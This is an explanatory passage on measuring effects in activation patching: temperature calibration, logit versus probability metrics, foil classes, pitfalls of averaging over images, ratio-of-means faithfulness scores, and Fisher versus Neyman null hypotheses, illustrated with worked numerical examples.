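Researchers choose temperatures to improve calibration, usually by fitting T on labelled images held out from training. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Fitted temperatures can be far from 1. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical cell images, the fitted temperature for two transformers was about 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed. Accuracy stayed the same to four decimal places. In a two-class model, a temperature of 0.25 would raise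 the effect of 0.46 in the table to 0.96.

Some image classifiers are overconfident and others underconfident, by different amounts. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six models on ImageNet and found that the newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident, while the older ones, including a standard vision transformer, tended to be overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.094 for ConvNeXt and 0.038 for the vision transformer. Fitting a temperature reduced these gaps to 0.016 and 0.021. If a layer in one of these two models has a larger mean indirect effect than a layer in the other, the scale of the models' logits may account for some of the difference.

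Knowing the type of model isn't enough to correct for this. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images. On ImageNet, however, ConvNeXt had been less well calibrated than the vision transformer. Training also affects calibration. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) used label smoothing, which trains a model towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class. All of its brain-scan classifiers were underconfident, with fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68.

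Fitting a temperature to each model before patching would make their probabilities easier to compare on ordinary images. But patching also uses corrupted images, where the fitted temperature may no longer suit the model. Hekler and colleagues tested this with blur, noise, fog and other kinds of damage. Damage generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, by an amount that varied between models. For EVA, at the two most severe levels of damage, a temperature fitted on undamaged images widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

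Softmax saturates even if the model is perfectly calibrated. When a model outputs 0.99 for the correct class and is right 99% of the time at that confidence, the slope of the probability with respect to that class's logit is still about 0.01, and a patch can raise the probability by at most 0.01.

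## What do logits, KL divergence and accuracy measure instead?

Researchers can avoid saturation by scoring a patch on the logits. But a score built on logits can rise while the correct class becomes less likely, and several scores can rise when a patch has simply broken the model. These are the usual alternatives to the probability of the correct class c:

- Raw logit: z_c, the last layer's output for the correct class.
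- Logit difference: z_c − z_f, where f is the foil class. It equals ln(p_c/p_f), the log-odds between the two classes.
- Margin: ln(p_c/(1 − p_c)), the log-odds of the correct class against all the wrong classes together.
- Log-probability: ln p_c.
- KL divergence from the clean output: Σ_k p_clean(k) ln(p_clean(k)/p_patched(k)), summed over all classes. It is zero when the patched and clean probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
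- Accuracy: the share of images on which the correct class has the highest logit. Some researchers count prediction flips instead, the share of images on which the patch changes the predicted class.

### Three patches on one image

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and the photograph shows a cat. In the clean run the logits are 4, 1 and 0, so the cat class has a probability of 0.94. In the corrupted run they are 1, 3 and 0. The cat class then has a probability of e/(e + e³ + 1) = 0.114, and the model predicts dog. The table gives each measure's score for three possible patches.

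| Measure | Corrupted run (1, 3, 0) | Patch to (3, 5, 2) | Patch to (1, 1, 4) | Patch to (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.045 | 0.333 |
| Raw logit of cat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference, cat − dog | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin of cat | −2.05 | −2.05 | −3.05 | −0.69 |
| Log-probability of cat | −2.17 | −2.17 | −3.09 | −1.10 |
| KL divergence from clean (lower is closer) | 1.82 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 0.82 |
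| Predicted class | dog | dog | truck | tie |

None of these patches helps the model recognise the cat. The patch to (3, 5, 2) adds 2 to every logit, so the indirect effect in raw logits is 2 even though no probability changes. The patch to (1, 1, 4) makes the cat and dog logits equal, which raises the difference between them by 2. But it also raises the probability of "truck" to 91%, and the cat's probability falls by more than half.

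The patch to (0, 0, 0) erases everything the model had computed about the image, so all three classes become equally probable. The cat's probability nearly triples, and the logit difference, margin, log-probability and KL divergence also improve. Only the raw logit gets worse, and only because the patch happens to use zeros. A patch to (5, 5, 5) would produce the same probabilities but raise the cat's logit by 4.

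### The raw logit has no fixed zero

Adding the same number t to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by exp(t), and this factor cancels:

exp(z_c + t) / Σ_k exp(z_k + t) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Adding the same number t to the logit of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not fix the overall level of the logits. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have very different logits, and t can vary from image to image.

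In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this freedom to make Grad-CAM produce misleading heatmaps, which are meant to show the image regions that support a class. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to each position in one layer's activation maps. It averages the gradients within each map and uses the averages as weights to add the maps together. The score can be the class's logit or its probability.

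Lerma and Lucas took VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and altered it by adding ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original. But its heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change.

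Lerma and Lucas showed only a few images, but the result for probabilities follows from the algebra, so it holds for any image. More training would not remove the alteration, because the alteration has no effect on the loss. They suggest that someone could tamper with a publicly shared model in this way, and that a similar shift might conceivably arise by accident, but they do not show that this happens in ordinary models.

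The same alteration would make raw logits misleading in activation patching. If a researcher patched the corner activations of the altered VGG19, the added term t could change the raw logit of every class a great deal without affecting the prediction. It would not affect logit differences or margins, because it cancels in both, so the demonstration is an argument against raw logits but not against every score computed from logits.

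Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, but find that it tends to work in practice. They suggest making sure the logits have a mean of zero. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a similar correction for multiple-choice questions. It measures the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the mean logit of all four options, because a component can also support an answer by lowering the logits of the others. In the cat example, the patch to (3, 5, 2) leaves this score unchanged, the patch to (1, 1, 4) lowers it by 0.67, and the patch to (0, 0, 0) raises it by 0.33.

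*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses the raw logit of the original answer to measure effects in a language model. It also tests the logit of the corrupted answer and the difference between the two logits, and reports no significant difference in the flow of information that the three scores reveal. It uses the original answer's logit partly because that score is easier to scale between 0 and 1. The scaling divides the fall in the logit by the clean logit, so the result depends on the zero point of the logits, which is arbitrary. A fall from 10 to 5 counts as 50%, but if every logit were 90 higher, the same change would be a fall from 100 to 95, or 5%. This doesn't affect how components rank on a single prompt, because they all share the same divisor, but it can distort comparisons between prompts or models.

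### How do logit and probability heatmaps relate?

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proved that a Grad-CAM heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps. Write E_k for the heatmap computed from the logit of class k, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values. The heatmap for the probability of class c is then

p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

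The proof uses the chain rule. The probability p_c changes at the rate p_c(1 − p_c) as the logit of class c rises, and at the rate −p_c p_k as the logit of another class k rises. Collecting the terms gives the formula.

The probability heatmap thus compares the correct class with every rival, giving more weight to more probable rivals. In the corrupted cat run, "dog" gets 95% of the weight and "truck" gets 5%. Anything that all the logit heatmaps share cancels out, including the bright corner that Lerma and Lucas created. Cai gives an example with no tampering. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the probability heatmap did not. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the same contrast between gradients of a class's probability and gradients of its logit.

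The weights in Cai's formula add up to p_c(1 − p_c), the slope of the softmax curve, so the heatmap fades as the probability approaches 1. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal. Cai instead computes heatmaps from the sum of the raw logit and the log-probability. This restores the signal, but the raw logit makes the result depend on an arbitrary zero again.

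The margin avoids both problems. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by p_c(1 − p_c), so the weights on the rivals always add up to 1. Dividing a single image's heatmap by one number doesn't change which regions stand out, so probability, log-probability and margin should give the same Grad-CAM picture after rescaling, apart from rounding errors at extreme probabilities. This fits an example in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), where Grad-CAM heatmaps from probabilities and log-probabilities were barely distinguishable.

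Cai's formula is for infinitesimal changes, but activation patching makes a large one, so the formula is only a guide to how a patch scores when measured by probability. The weights can shift during the change. After the patch to (1, 1, 4), "truck" has 95% of the weight.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that whether logits or probabilities work better depends on the attribution method. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appeared in the image, so they knew which pixels a good heatmap should highlight. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference image did better with logits. For methods that use the gradient at the input,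 the better choice varied between datasets.

The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes increased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes. But they compared only three datasets, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, which also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

### Choosing a foil

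The word "foil" comes from philosophical work on explanation, where "Why P?" often means "Why P rather than Q?" and Q is the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the term to a 1990 work by Lipton and illustrates it with Elmo drinking water. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he didn't drink tea instead. The paper notes that choosing the foil for a classifier is not trivial.

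Many experiments on language models have a natural wrong answer to compare with the right one, such as "John" when the right answer is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference in such cases because it cancels out components that raise the logits of both names. On images, the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits would also cancel out a component that responds to fur and raises both equally. This helps a researcher who wants to know how the model tells cats from dogs, but not one who wants to know how it recognises a cat at all, because the response to fur is part of that answer.

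A classifier with ten classes has only nine possible foils for each image, so a researcher can report them all. With 1,000 classes there are 999, and she needs a rule. Three are available:

- Use the same foil for every image. This is simple but often irrelevant. If the foil is always "cat", the score may hardly change when a patch corrects an automobile that the model had mistaken for a truck.
- Use the most probable wrong class. In the corrupted run, this is often the class that the model predicted by mistake. But if the foil then stays fixed, the score misses cases where a patch promotes a third class, as the patch to (1, 1, 4) does.
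- Use all the wrong classes through the margin. No choice is needed, but the score no longer separates telling a cat from a dog from telling a cat from a truck.

A researcher can partly fix the second rule by finding the most probable wrong class again after the patch. The patch to (1, 1, 4) then changes the cat's lead over its strongest rival from −2 to −3, which correctly counts as harm. The sign of this lead also shows whether the prediction is right. However, the foil may change from one layer to the next, so two layers' scores may compare the correct class with different wrong classes.

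When there are many classes, the margin can be much lower than the lead over the strongest rival. The difference is between 0 and ln(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, so it can reach 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 5 and the other 999 classes all have logits of 0. The model predicts "cat" with a lead of 5, but the probability of "cat" is only 0.13 and its margin is −1.9, because the other classes' small probabilities add up to 0.87.

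Work on image explanations has tried several foils. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?" and shows separate heatmaps for the nearest rival class and for randomly chosen ones. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) scored visual concepts for pairs of ImageNet classes by their effect on the difference between the two logits, which they call a margin. They split each effect into the part due to the correct class and the part due to the foil. This separates concepts that affect both classes from those that affect only one or push the two logits apart. They report that the method revealed behaviour specific to a class pair, which ordinary importance scores did not show.

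The same split is useful in activation patching. The patches to (1, 1, 4) and (0, 0, 0) both raise the difference between cat and dog by 2. The patch to (1, 1, 4) lowers only the dog's logit, by 2, while the patch to (0, 0, 0) lowers the dog's logit by 3 and the cat's by 1. The cat's logit doesn't rise in either case, but the difference alone doesn't show this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately for this reason.

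### When a broken model looks like a recovery

In a corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any damage to the model tends to make its output more even, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and so raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda list this false positive as a weakness of the logit difference and a possible weakness of the raw logit. They list probability, log-probability and accuracy as free of it.

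For probability, this is nearly true when there are many possible outputs, but not when there are few. A patch that makes all K logits equal gives every class a probability of 1/K. If the correct class had less than that in the corrupted run, its probability rises, and the false indirect effect is

1/K − p_corrupted

A patch that makes every class equally likely can raise the probability of the correct class by up to 0.33 with three classes and 0.10 with ten. The limit is 0.001 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.00002 with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The greyscale study has ten classes. If a model gave the correct class a probability of 0.02 for a grey deer, such a patch would raise it to 0.10, which is 9% of the improvement from a full recovery to 0.90.

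Unlike probability, log-probability and margin can rise a lot when a patch only levels the logits, because they measure ratios. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.00001 in the corrupted run. Making all the logits equal raises the probability by only about 0.001, but it raises the log-probability and the margin by 4.6 each, which would look like a large effect.

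A large number of classes also protects less against a patch that weakens the output without erasing it. Suppose an ImageNet classifier has a logit of 12 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other 998 classes. The cat's probability is 0.047. A patch that shrinks every logit by a third raises it to 0.092, although the classes keep their order and nothing in the patch favours cats. Shrinking all the logits can bring the second-ranked class close to 0.5 at most, and only if the remaining classes have almost no probability. The probability of the predicted class helps to reveal the problem, because it falls from 0.95 to 0.68 in this example and from 0.84 to 0.33 in the three-class example.

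### Log-probability and KL divergence

Log-probability rises almost one-for-one with the margin when the correct class is unlikely, but levels off as the class becomes likely. Raising the margin from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016 to the log-probability. Heimersheim and Nanda consider log-probability a good metric overall, but count this levelling-off among its main flaws. Log-probability also doesn't show whether a patch raised the correct class's logit or lowered the logits of other classes, and these two effects may involve different mechanisms.

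KL divergence from the clean output requires neither a label nor a foil. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for comparing a model's full output rather than its performance on one task. They also point out that a circuit with only half of the helpful components may seem to recover the model's full performance if it leaves out all the harmful ones. Arthur Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence as a remedy, because any departure from the original output then counts as an error, even an improvement. The disadvantage is that KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the task.

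KL divergence gives little information beyond log-probability on images where the clean run assigns one class almost all the probability. The other classes then contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the divergence is close to −ln p_patched for that class. KL divergence is more informative when the clean run spreads its probability over several classes, such as similar breeds of dog. It also measures distance from the clean output even when the clean prediction is wrong, so a patch that restores a mistake counts as a success.

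Some researchers instead measure KL divergence from the corrupted output, to see how far a patch moves the model away from it. But the patch may move the model somewhere other than towards the clean output, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out in a study of how language models refuse requests. In the cat example, the clean output has a divergence of 2.24 from the corrupted output, while the output after the patch to (1, 1, 4) has a divergence of 2.44. This measure would therefore count the patch as more than a full recovery, even though it makes the model predict a truck.

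The refusal study tests a directional version:

KL(corrupted ‖ patched) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

This score is high when the patched output is far from the corrupted output and close to the clean one. It is 2.24 for a full recovery in the cat example and about −0.3 for the patch to (1, 1, 4). In the study's experiments, the directional version performed similarly to logit difference, which remained the main metric because it is better established.

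### Accuracy and thresholds

People often ultimately care about accuracy, but it changes only when a patch raises the correct class's logit above all the others. Suppose an image shows a cat, the cat logit is 2 below the dog logit, and patching any one of four layers raises it by 0.6 relative to the dog logit. Patching one layer leaves the prediction unchanged, so each layer appears to have no effect, although patching all four together corrects the prediction. If the cat logit had started only 0.5 below the dog logit, patching any one of the layers would have corrected it.

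In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched a single direction in the activations of one MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They used the same kind of John-and-Mary sentences as Zhang and Nanda, and copied the direction from a sentence in which the two names had swapped places. Before patching, the model's average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Patching reduced the logit difference by an average of 46.7% but made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that such an effect matters even if it rarely changes the answer, because three components of that strength would together reliably change it.

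However, a large effect on the logit difference doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched direction. When Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP layer, the logit difference rose slightly, by 8%. They concluded that patching the single direction had switched on a normally inactive pathway. Logit difference was the better measure of how much the single-direction patch changed the output, but researchers couldn't tell from either metric that the pathway was artificial.

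Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring which components matter. They consider accuracy more suitable for testing a finished hypothesis, when a researcher patches many components together to check whether the model still gets the answer right. At that stage, they expect all the metrics to agree.

### The case for probability

Probability gives sensible scores for two of the three patches in the cat example. It shows no effect for the patch that adds 2 to every logit and a harmful effect for the one that makes the model predict a truck. This is because probability depends on every rival class, which matters when there is no obvious foil. Classifiers also normally report probabilities to users, so an effect of 0.35 is easy to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's logits.

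Lerma and Lucas also argue from how classifiers are trained. For an image of class c, the usual loss is −ln p_c, so the value and gradient of p_c are enough to work out how an activation affects the loss. The gradient of the logit z_c is not enough, because the loss also depends on every other logit. They conclude that probabilities are generally the better basis for gradient-based explanations, except in methods such as Grad-CAM that work poorly when gradients vanish. Their argument rules out the raw logit, but it supports log-probability and margin just as well as probability, since each is a function of p_c alone.

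In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions by patching between versions of a question with the correct answer under different letters. They report both logits and probabilities. Like Zhang and Nanda, they value logits for revealing components that lower an answer's score. They argue that probabilities show how an answer compares with every other token in the vocabulary, separate changes specific to that answer from changes to all the logits, and make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales. Differences in calibration still limit comparisons between models.

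Heimersheim and Nanda also advise computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the network, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single result. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. That is reasonable for a task with two plausible answers, but less so for an image classifier with many. In the cat example, it would mean trusting a rise of 2 in the cat's logit relative to the dog's, even though the model now assigns truck a probability of 91%.

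## How can an average hide what happens in single images?

Even when a score suits the question, ranking layers by their average score can give an order that holds for few of the images. The table gives invented indirect effects for three layers on ten images.

| Layer | Effect on each image | Mean | Mean size, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 on all ten | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | +0.30 on five, −0.30 on five | 0 | 0.30 |
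| 3 | +0.90 on one, 0 on nine | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Layer 3 has the highest mean, although patching it has no effect on nine of the ten images. Patching layer 2 changes the probability of the correct class by 0.30 on every image, yet layer 2 has the lowest mean. Only layer 1's mean matches its effect on any single image.

### Cancellation

Layer 2's mean is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. This can happen when the same information improves the model's predictions on some images and worsens them on others. In CIFAR-10, for instance, a layer that passes on information about the colour green might make "frog" more probable for a frog and "automobile" less probable for a green car. The layer passes on the same information in both cases, but a score based on the correct class gives the two effects opposite signs.

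Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a medical study which found that drinking alcohol promoted infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and protected against it in older ones. The average effect over both groups could be near zero. They treat the finding as a case of interaction, where one variable's effect depends on the state of another. In a network, a component's effect can likewise depend on what the rest of the model is computing about the input.

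Cancellation can also occur before the patch. *Causality ≠ Invariance* patches an attention head with its mean activation over many clean prompts, which preserves what the prompts share but loses much of how they differ. If one number in the activation is +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the rest, its mean is 0, and patching in the mean can't show what either value does. This is acceptable when searching for heads that carry the same task across prompts, but it would miss a head that responds differently to each prompt.

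### Dominance by a few images

Layer 3's mean comes entirely from one image. Without that image, the mean falls from 0.09 to 0, while layer 1's stays at 0.05.

Measuring effects by probability limits this problem. No effect can exceed 1, so a single image can move the mean over N images by at most 1/N, or 0.001 for a set of 1,000. Likewise, a mean of 0.09 requires a positive effect on at least 9% of the images, which is a weak guarantee. The strongest state that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points over 1,000 statements. From this average alone, we can conclude only that restoring the state helped on at least about 87 of the statements.

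Logit differences and margins have no upper limit, so one extreme image can dominate the mean even over a large dataset. If a patch raises the margin by 20 on one image out of a hundred and by 0.1 on each of the others, the mean increase is about 0.30, and two thirds of it comes from that one image.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports geometric means of its patching scores, calculated from the average of their logarithms. For scores of 0.90 and 0.001, the ordinary mean is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.03. The geometric mean is less influenced by a few large scores but more influenced by very small ones. It requires positive numbers, so it doesn't work for plain indirect effects, which can be zero or negative.

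### Dilution

If the corruption does no harm to an image, there is nothing for a patch to restore. Such images pull the mean towards zero.

Suppose removing colour lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.70 on 400 photographs and by only 0.02 on the other 600. A layer that restores half of the lost probability on every photograph has an indirect effect of 0.35 on the first group and 0.01 on the second. Its mean indirect effect over all 1,000 photographs is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.146, less than half its effect on the first group.

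If every layer restores a fixed share of the loss, dilution shrinks all their means by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, but it can still mislead anyone who compares experiments. Suppose blurring the same photographs harms 800 of them, by the same amounts, and the layer again restores half of each loss. Its mean is now 0.282. A reader might conclude that the layer matters nearly twice as much for fine detail as for colour, although the experiments differ only in how many photographs each corruption harmed.

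The averages in *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers* include an unstated number of photographs that the model still classified correctly in greyscale. These photographs may have lowered the averages by diluting them.

Unharmed images can also add negative effects to the average instead of only diluting it, because their probability starts high and a patch can lower it far more than raise it. If the layer above lowered the probability by 0.20 on each of the 600 unharmed photographs, its mean effect would fall from 0.146 to 0.02.

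A total effect of zero also doesn't guarantee that every indirect effect is zero. Losing colour may lower the probability of the correct class through one layer and raise it through another, leaving it at 0.50. Patching the first layer alone could then raise it to 0.70. Wang and Lu left out all images with small total effects, which removes cases like this along with images where no layer had an effect.

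### Blurred peaks

Researchers often plot each layer's mean effect and look for the peak. The resulting curve may not resemble the curve for any single image.

Suppose that in a 12-layer network, half the images have an effect of 0.40 at layer 3, the other half have an effect of 0.40 at layer 9, and all other effects are 0.04. The mean curve then has two peaks of (0.40 + 0.04)/2 = 0.22, at layers 3 and 9. It suggests a process with two moderately important stages, but every image has a single peak nearly twice as high. If the images were instead divided equally among seven groups, each peaking at a different layer from 3 to 9, the mean would be 0.09 at all seven layers. A reader might then think that these layers contribute equally in each image.

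The highest point of the mean curve can even fall at a layer that is not the most important one for any image:

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the images | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second half of the images | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Layer 5 is a reasonable choice for the layer that helps most on average, but in a typical image the effect does not peak there.

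The greyscale study's mean curve peaks at layer 4 and again in the final layers, and it is ambiguous in the same way. Most photographs may have both peaks, or some may have only the early one and others only the late one. The students call the pattern generally common but don't report how many photographs show it.

### Unequal weighting by softmax

When the score is a probability, some images affect a plain mean more than others, even if their margins change by the same amount. This is because the slope of softmax depends on the starting probability.

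In the next example, half the images have a margin of −6 in the corrupted run and half have a margin of −1. Patching layer A helps only the first half, and patching layer B helps only the second.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin on the images it helps | −6 to −2 | −1 to 1 |
| Mean change in margin, all images | 2 | 1 |
| Change in probability on the images it helps | 0.117 | 0.462 |
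| Mean change in probability, all images | 0.058 | 0.231 |

Layer A's mean effect is twice layer B's when measured in margin, but only a quarter of layer B's when measured in probability. On average, each unit of margin that layer B adds therefore raises the probability about eight times as much as each unit that layer A adds.

The two means can also have opposite signs. If patching layer A also lowered the margin from −1 to −2 on the second half of the images, the mean change in margin would still be positive, at 1.5. But the probability would fall by 0.150 on the second half and rise by only 0.117 on the first, so the mean change in probability would be −0.017.

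A mean effect in probability depends mostly on images where the patch moves the correct class's probability through the middle of its range. Images where the model stays nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong, contribute little. A mean effect in margin, by contrast, can depend heavily on images where the probability barely changes. An image whose margin rises from −30 to −20 adds as much to the mean as five images that go from −1 to 1, although the model still gives the correct class almost no probability on that image.

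### Dividing by the total effect

Researchers often divide an indirect effect by the total effect to get the share of the damage that a patch repaired. For a whole dataset, they can do this in two ways:

mean of ratios = (1/N) Σ_i IE(i, l)/TE(i)

ratio of means = Σ_i IE(i, l) / Σ_i TE(i)

Averaging each image's ratio of patch effect to total effect can give a very different result from dividing the mean patch effect by the mean total effect. Suppose a patch has an effect of 0.40 on an image with a total effect of 0.80, and an effect of −0.10 on an image with a total effect of 0.02. The ratios are 0.5 and −5, and their mean is −2.25, which suggests that the patch does more than twice as much damage as the original corruption. The ratio of the means is 0.15/0.41 = 0.37, which suggests that the patch repairs over a third of that damage.

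The ratio of means is a weighted average of the ratios, with each image weighted by its total effect. Here the first image gets 98% of the weight, so the second image's extreme ratio hardly affects the result. The mean of ratios weights both images equally, so a ratio with a tiny denominator can dominate it.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that the order of averaging and dividing affects published results. They re-examined the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the John-and-Mary sentences. To test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the full model's behaviour, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average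 by the full model's, which gave 87%. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the scores were substantially higher.

Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A small denominator can produce such a score. For example, if the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. If a dataset contains one prompt like this and 99 on which the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit recovers 87% of it, the mean of the percentages is 286%, while the ratio of the means is 88%.

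Miller and colleagues see the variation between prompts as a problem with the circuit as well as with the arithmetic. They argue that if scores far above 100% balance scores below zero, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider the variation largely harmless. In one of their tasks, the model chose between singular and plural verbs, and they scored it by the probability of the correct forms minus that of the wrong ones. They measured unfaithfulness as the distance of the ratio from 1, so 0 is perfect. Even when they selected a separate circuit for each sentence, unfaithfulness was low for most sentences but reached about 20 for one. The extreme values came mostly from sentences where the full model's output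 barely differed between the clean and corrupted versions. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences.

Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio of means, which equals the ratio of sums. They add that most methods for finding circuits already average each connection's importance over the dataset, so a score based on summed behaviour suits the circuits those methods are designed to find.

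Their evidence suggests that division caused the most extreme scores, but it doesn't refute Miller and colleagues' objection. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50% in Miller and colleagues' data, and a few tiny denominators would not widen it much. Wu and colleagues also found a real difference between sentences. When the full model's response was weak, importance was spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of it.

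A ratio above 1 can have several causes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defines faithfulness as an average normalised ratio and reports a value of 3.48 for one circuit. It attributes this value to harmful components that the circuit probably left out. That is plausible, but if the ratio was computed for each prompt and then averaged, a few small denominators could also have raised the average.

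*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score the quality of answers, divides each effect by the original difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer. A value of 1 means the patch removed the preference completely. If the model had scored the two answers almost equally, even a trivial change would produce a large value.

The ratio of means can also fail. Suppose the second image in the two-image example has a total effect of −0.75, because removing the colour happened to help the model. The two total effects now have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the denominator, so the ratio of means becomes 0.30/0.05 = 6, an apparent recovery of 600%, although the separate ratios are only 0.50 and 0.13. When the total effects are all equal, the ratio of means is the mean indirect effect divided by a constant, so it would still be zero for layer 2 in the first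 table.

### Zero on average and zero on every image

A mean of zero is a weaker finding than no effect on any image. Statisticians have distinguished these two claims since the 1920s and 1930s, when Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher developed different ways to analyse randomised experiments. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, states both as null hypotheses, the claims of "no effect" that an experiment tries to reject. For one layer l, they become:

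Neyman's null: (1/N) Σ_i IE(i, l) = 0

Fisher's null: IE(i, l) = 0 for every image i

Fisher's null, that the effect is zero on every image, implies Neyman's null, that the average effect is zero. The reverse holds only if the effect is the same on every image. At layer 2, the average effect is exactly zero, but the effect is nonzero on all ten images.

Neyman focused on the average for a practical reason. According to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), he apparently saw less use in detecting effects on single units if they averaged to zero. That makes sense when choosing one treatment for everybody, but less so when studying what a layer does, because a layer can help on half the images and harm on the other half even if its average effect is zero.

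In a medical trial, nobody can observe the treatment's effect on an individual patient, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Under Fisher's null, the treatment affects no one, so each patient's outcome would have been the same in the other group. Since this fills in every missing outcome, the investigator can reshuffle the group labels many times and see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) explains that Neyman's null doesn't determine the missing outcomes, because it allows effects to differ between patients.

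Statisticians are still working out when Fisher's test is also valid for Neyman's null. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves that the test is valid for yes-or-no outcomes in several common designs, including experiments with two groups of equal size.

With outcomes missing, tests can seem to show that a treatment has an average effect without affecting anyone. Ding simulated 1,000 random assignments of an experiment in which both nulls were false. In 15 of them, the tests rejected Neyman's null of no average effect but not Fisher's null of no effect on anyone. The reverse never happened. When the groups differed in size and outcomes varied more under treatment, the tests rejected only Neyman's null in 62 assignments. The tests can disagree this way because they differ in their power to detect an effect.

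Activation patching avoids this difficulty because, as Vig and colleagues pointed out, a researcher can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention. *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022), following the statistician Paul Holland, names two assumptions that allow a researcher to infer an effect on a single unit. Temporal stability means that the result doesn't depend on when the treatment happens, and causal transience means that the first treatment leaves nothing behind that could alter the second. A trained classifier with fixed weights satisfies both, as people rarely do, because it gives the same output for the same image every time and a run doesn't change it.

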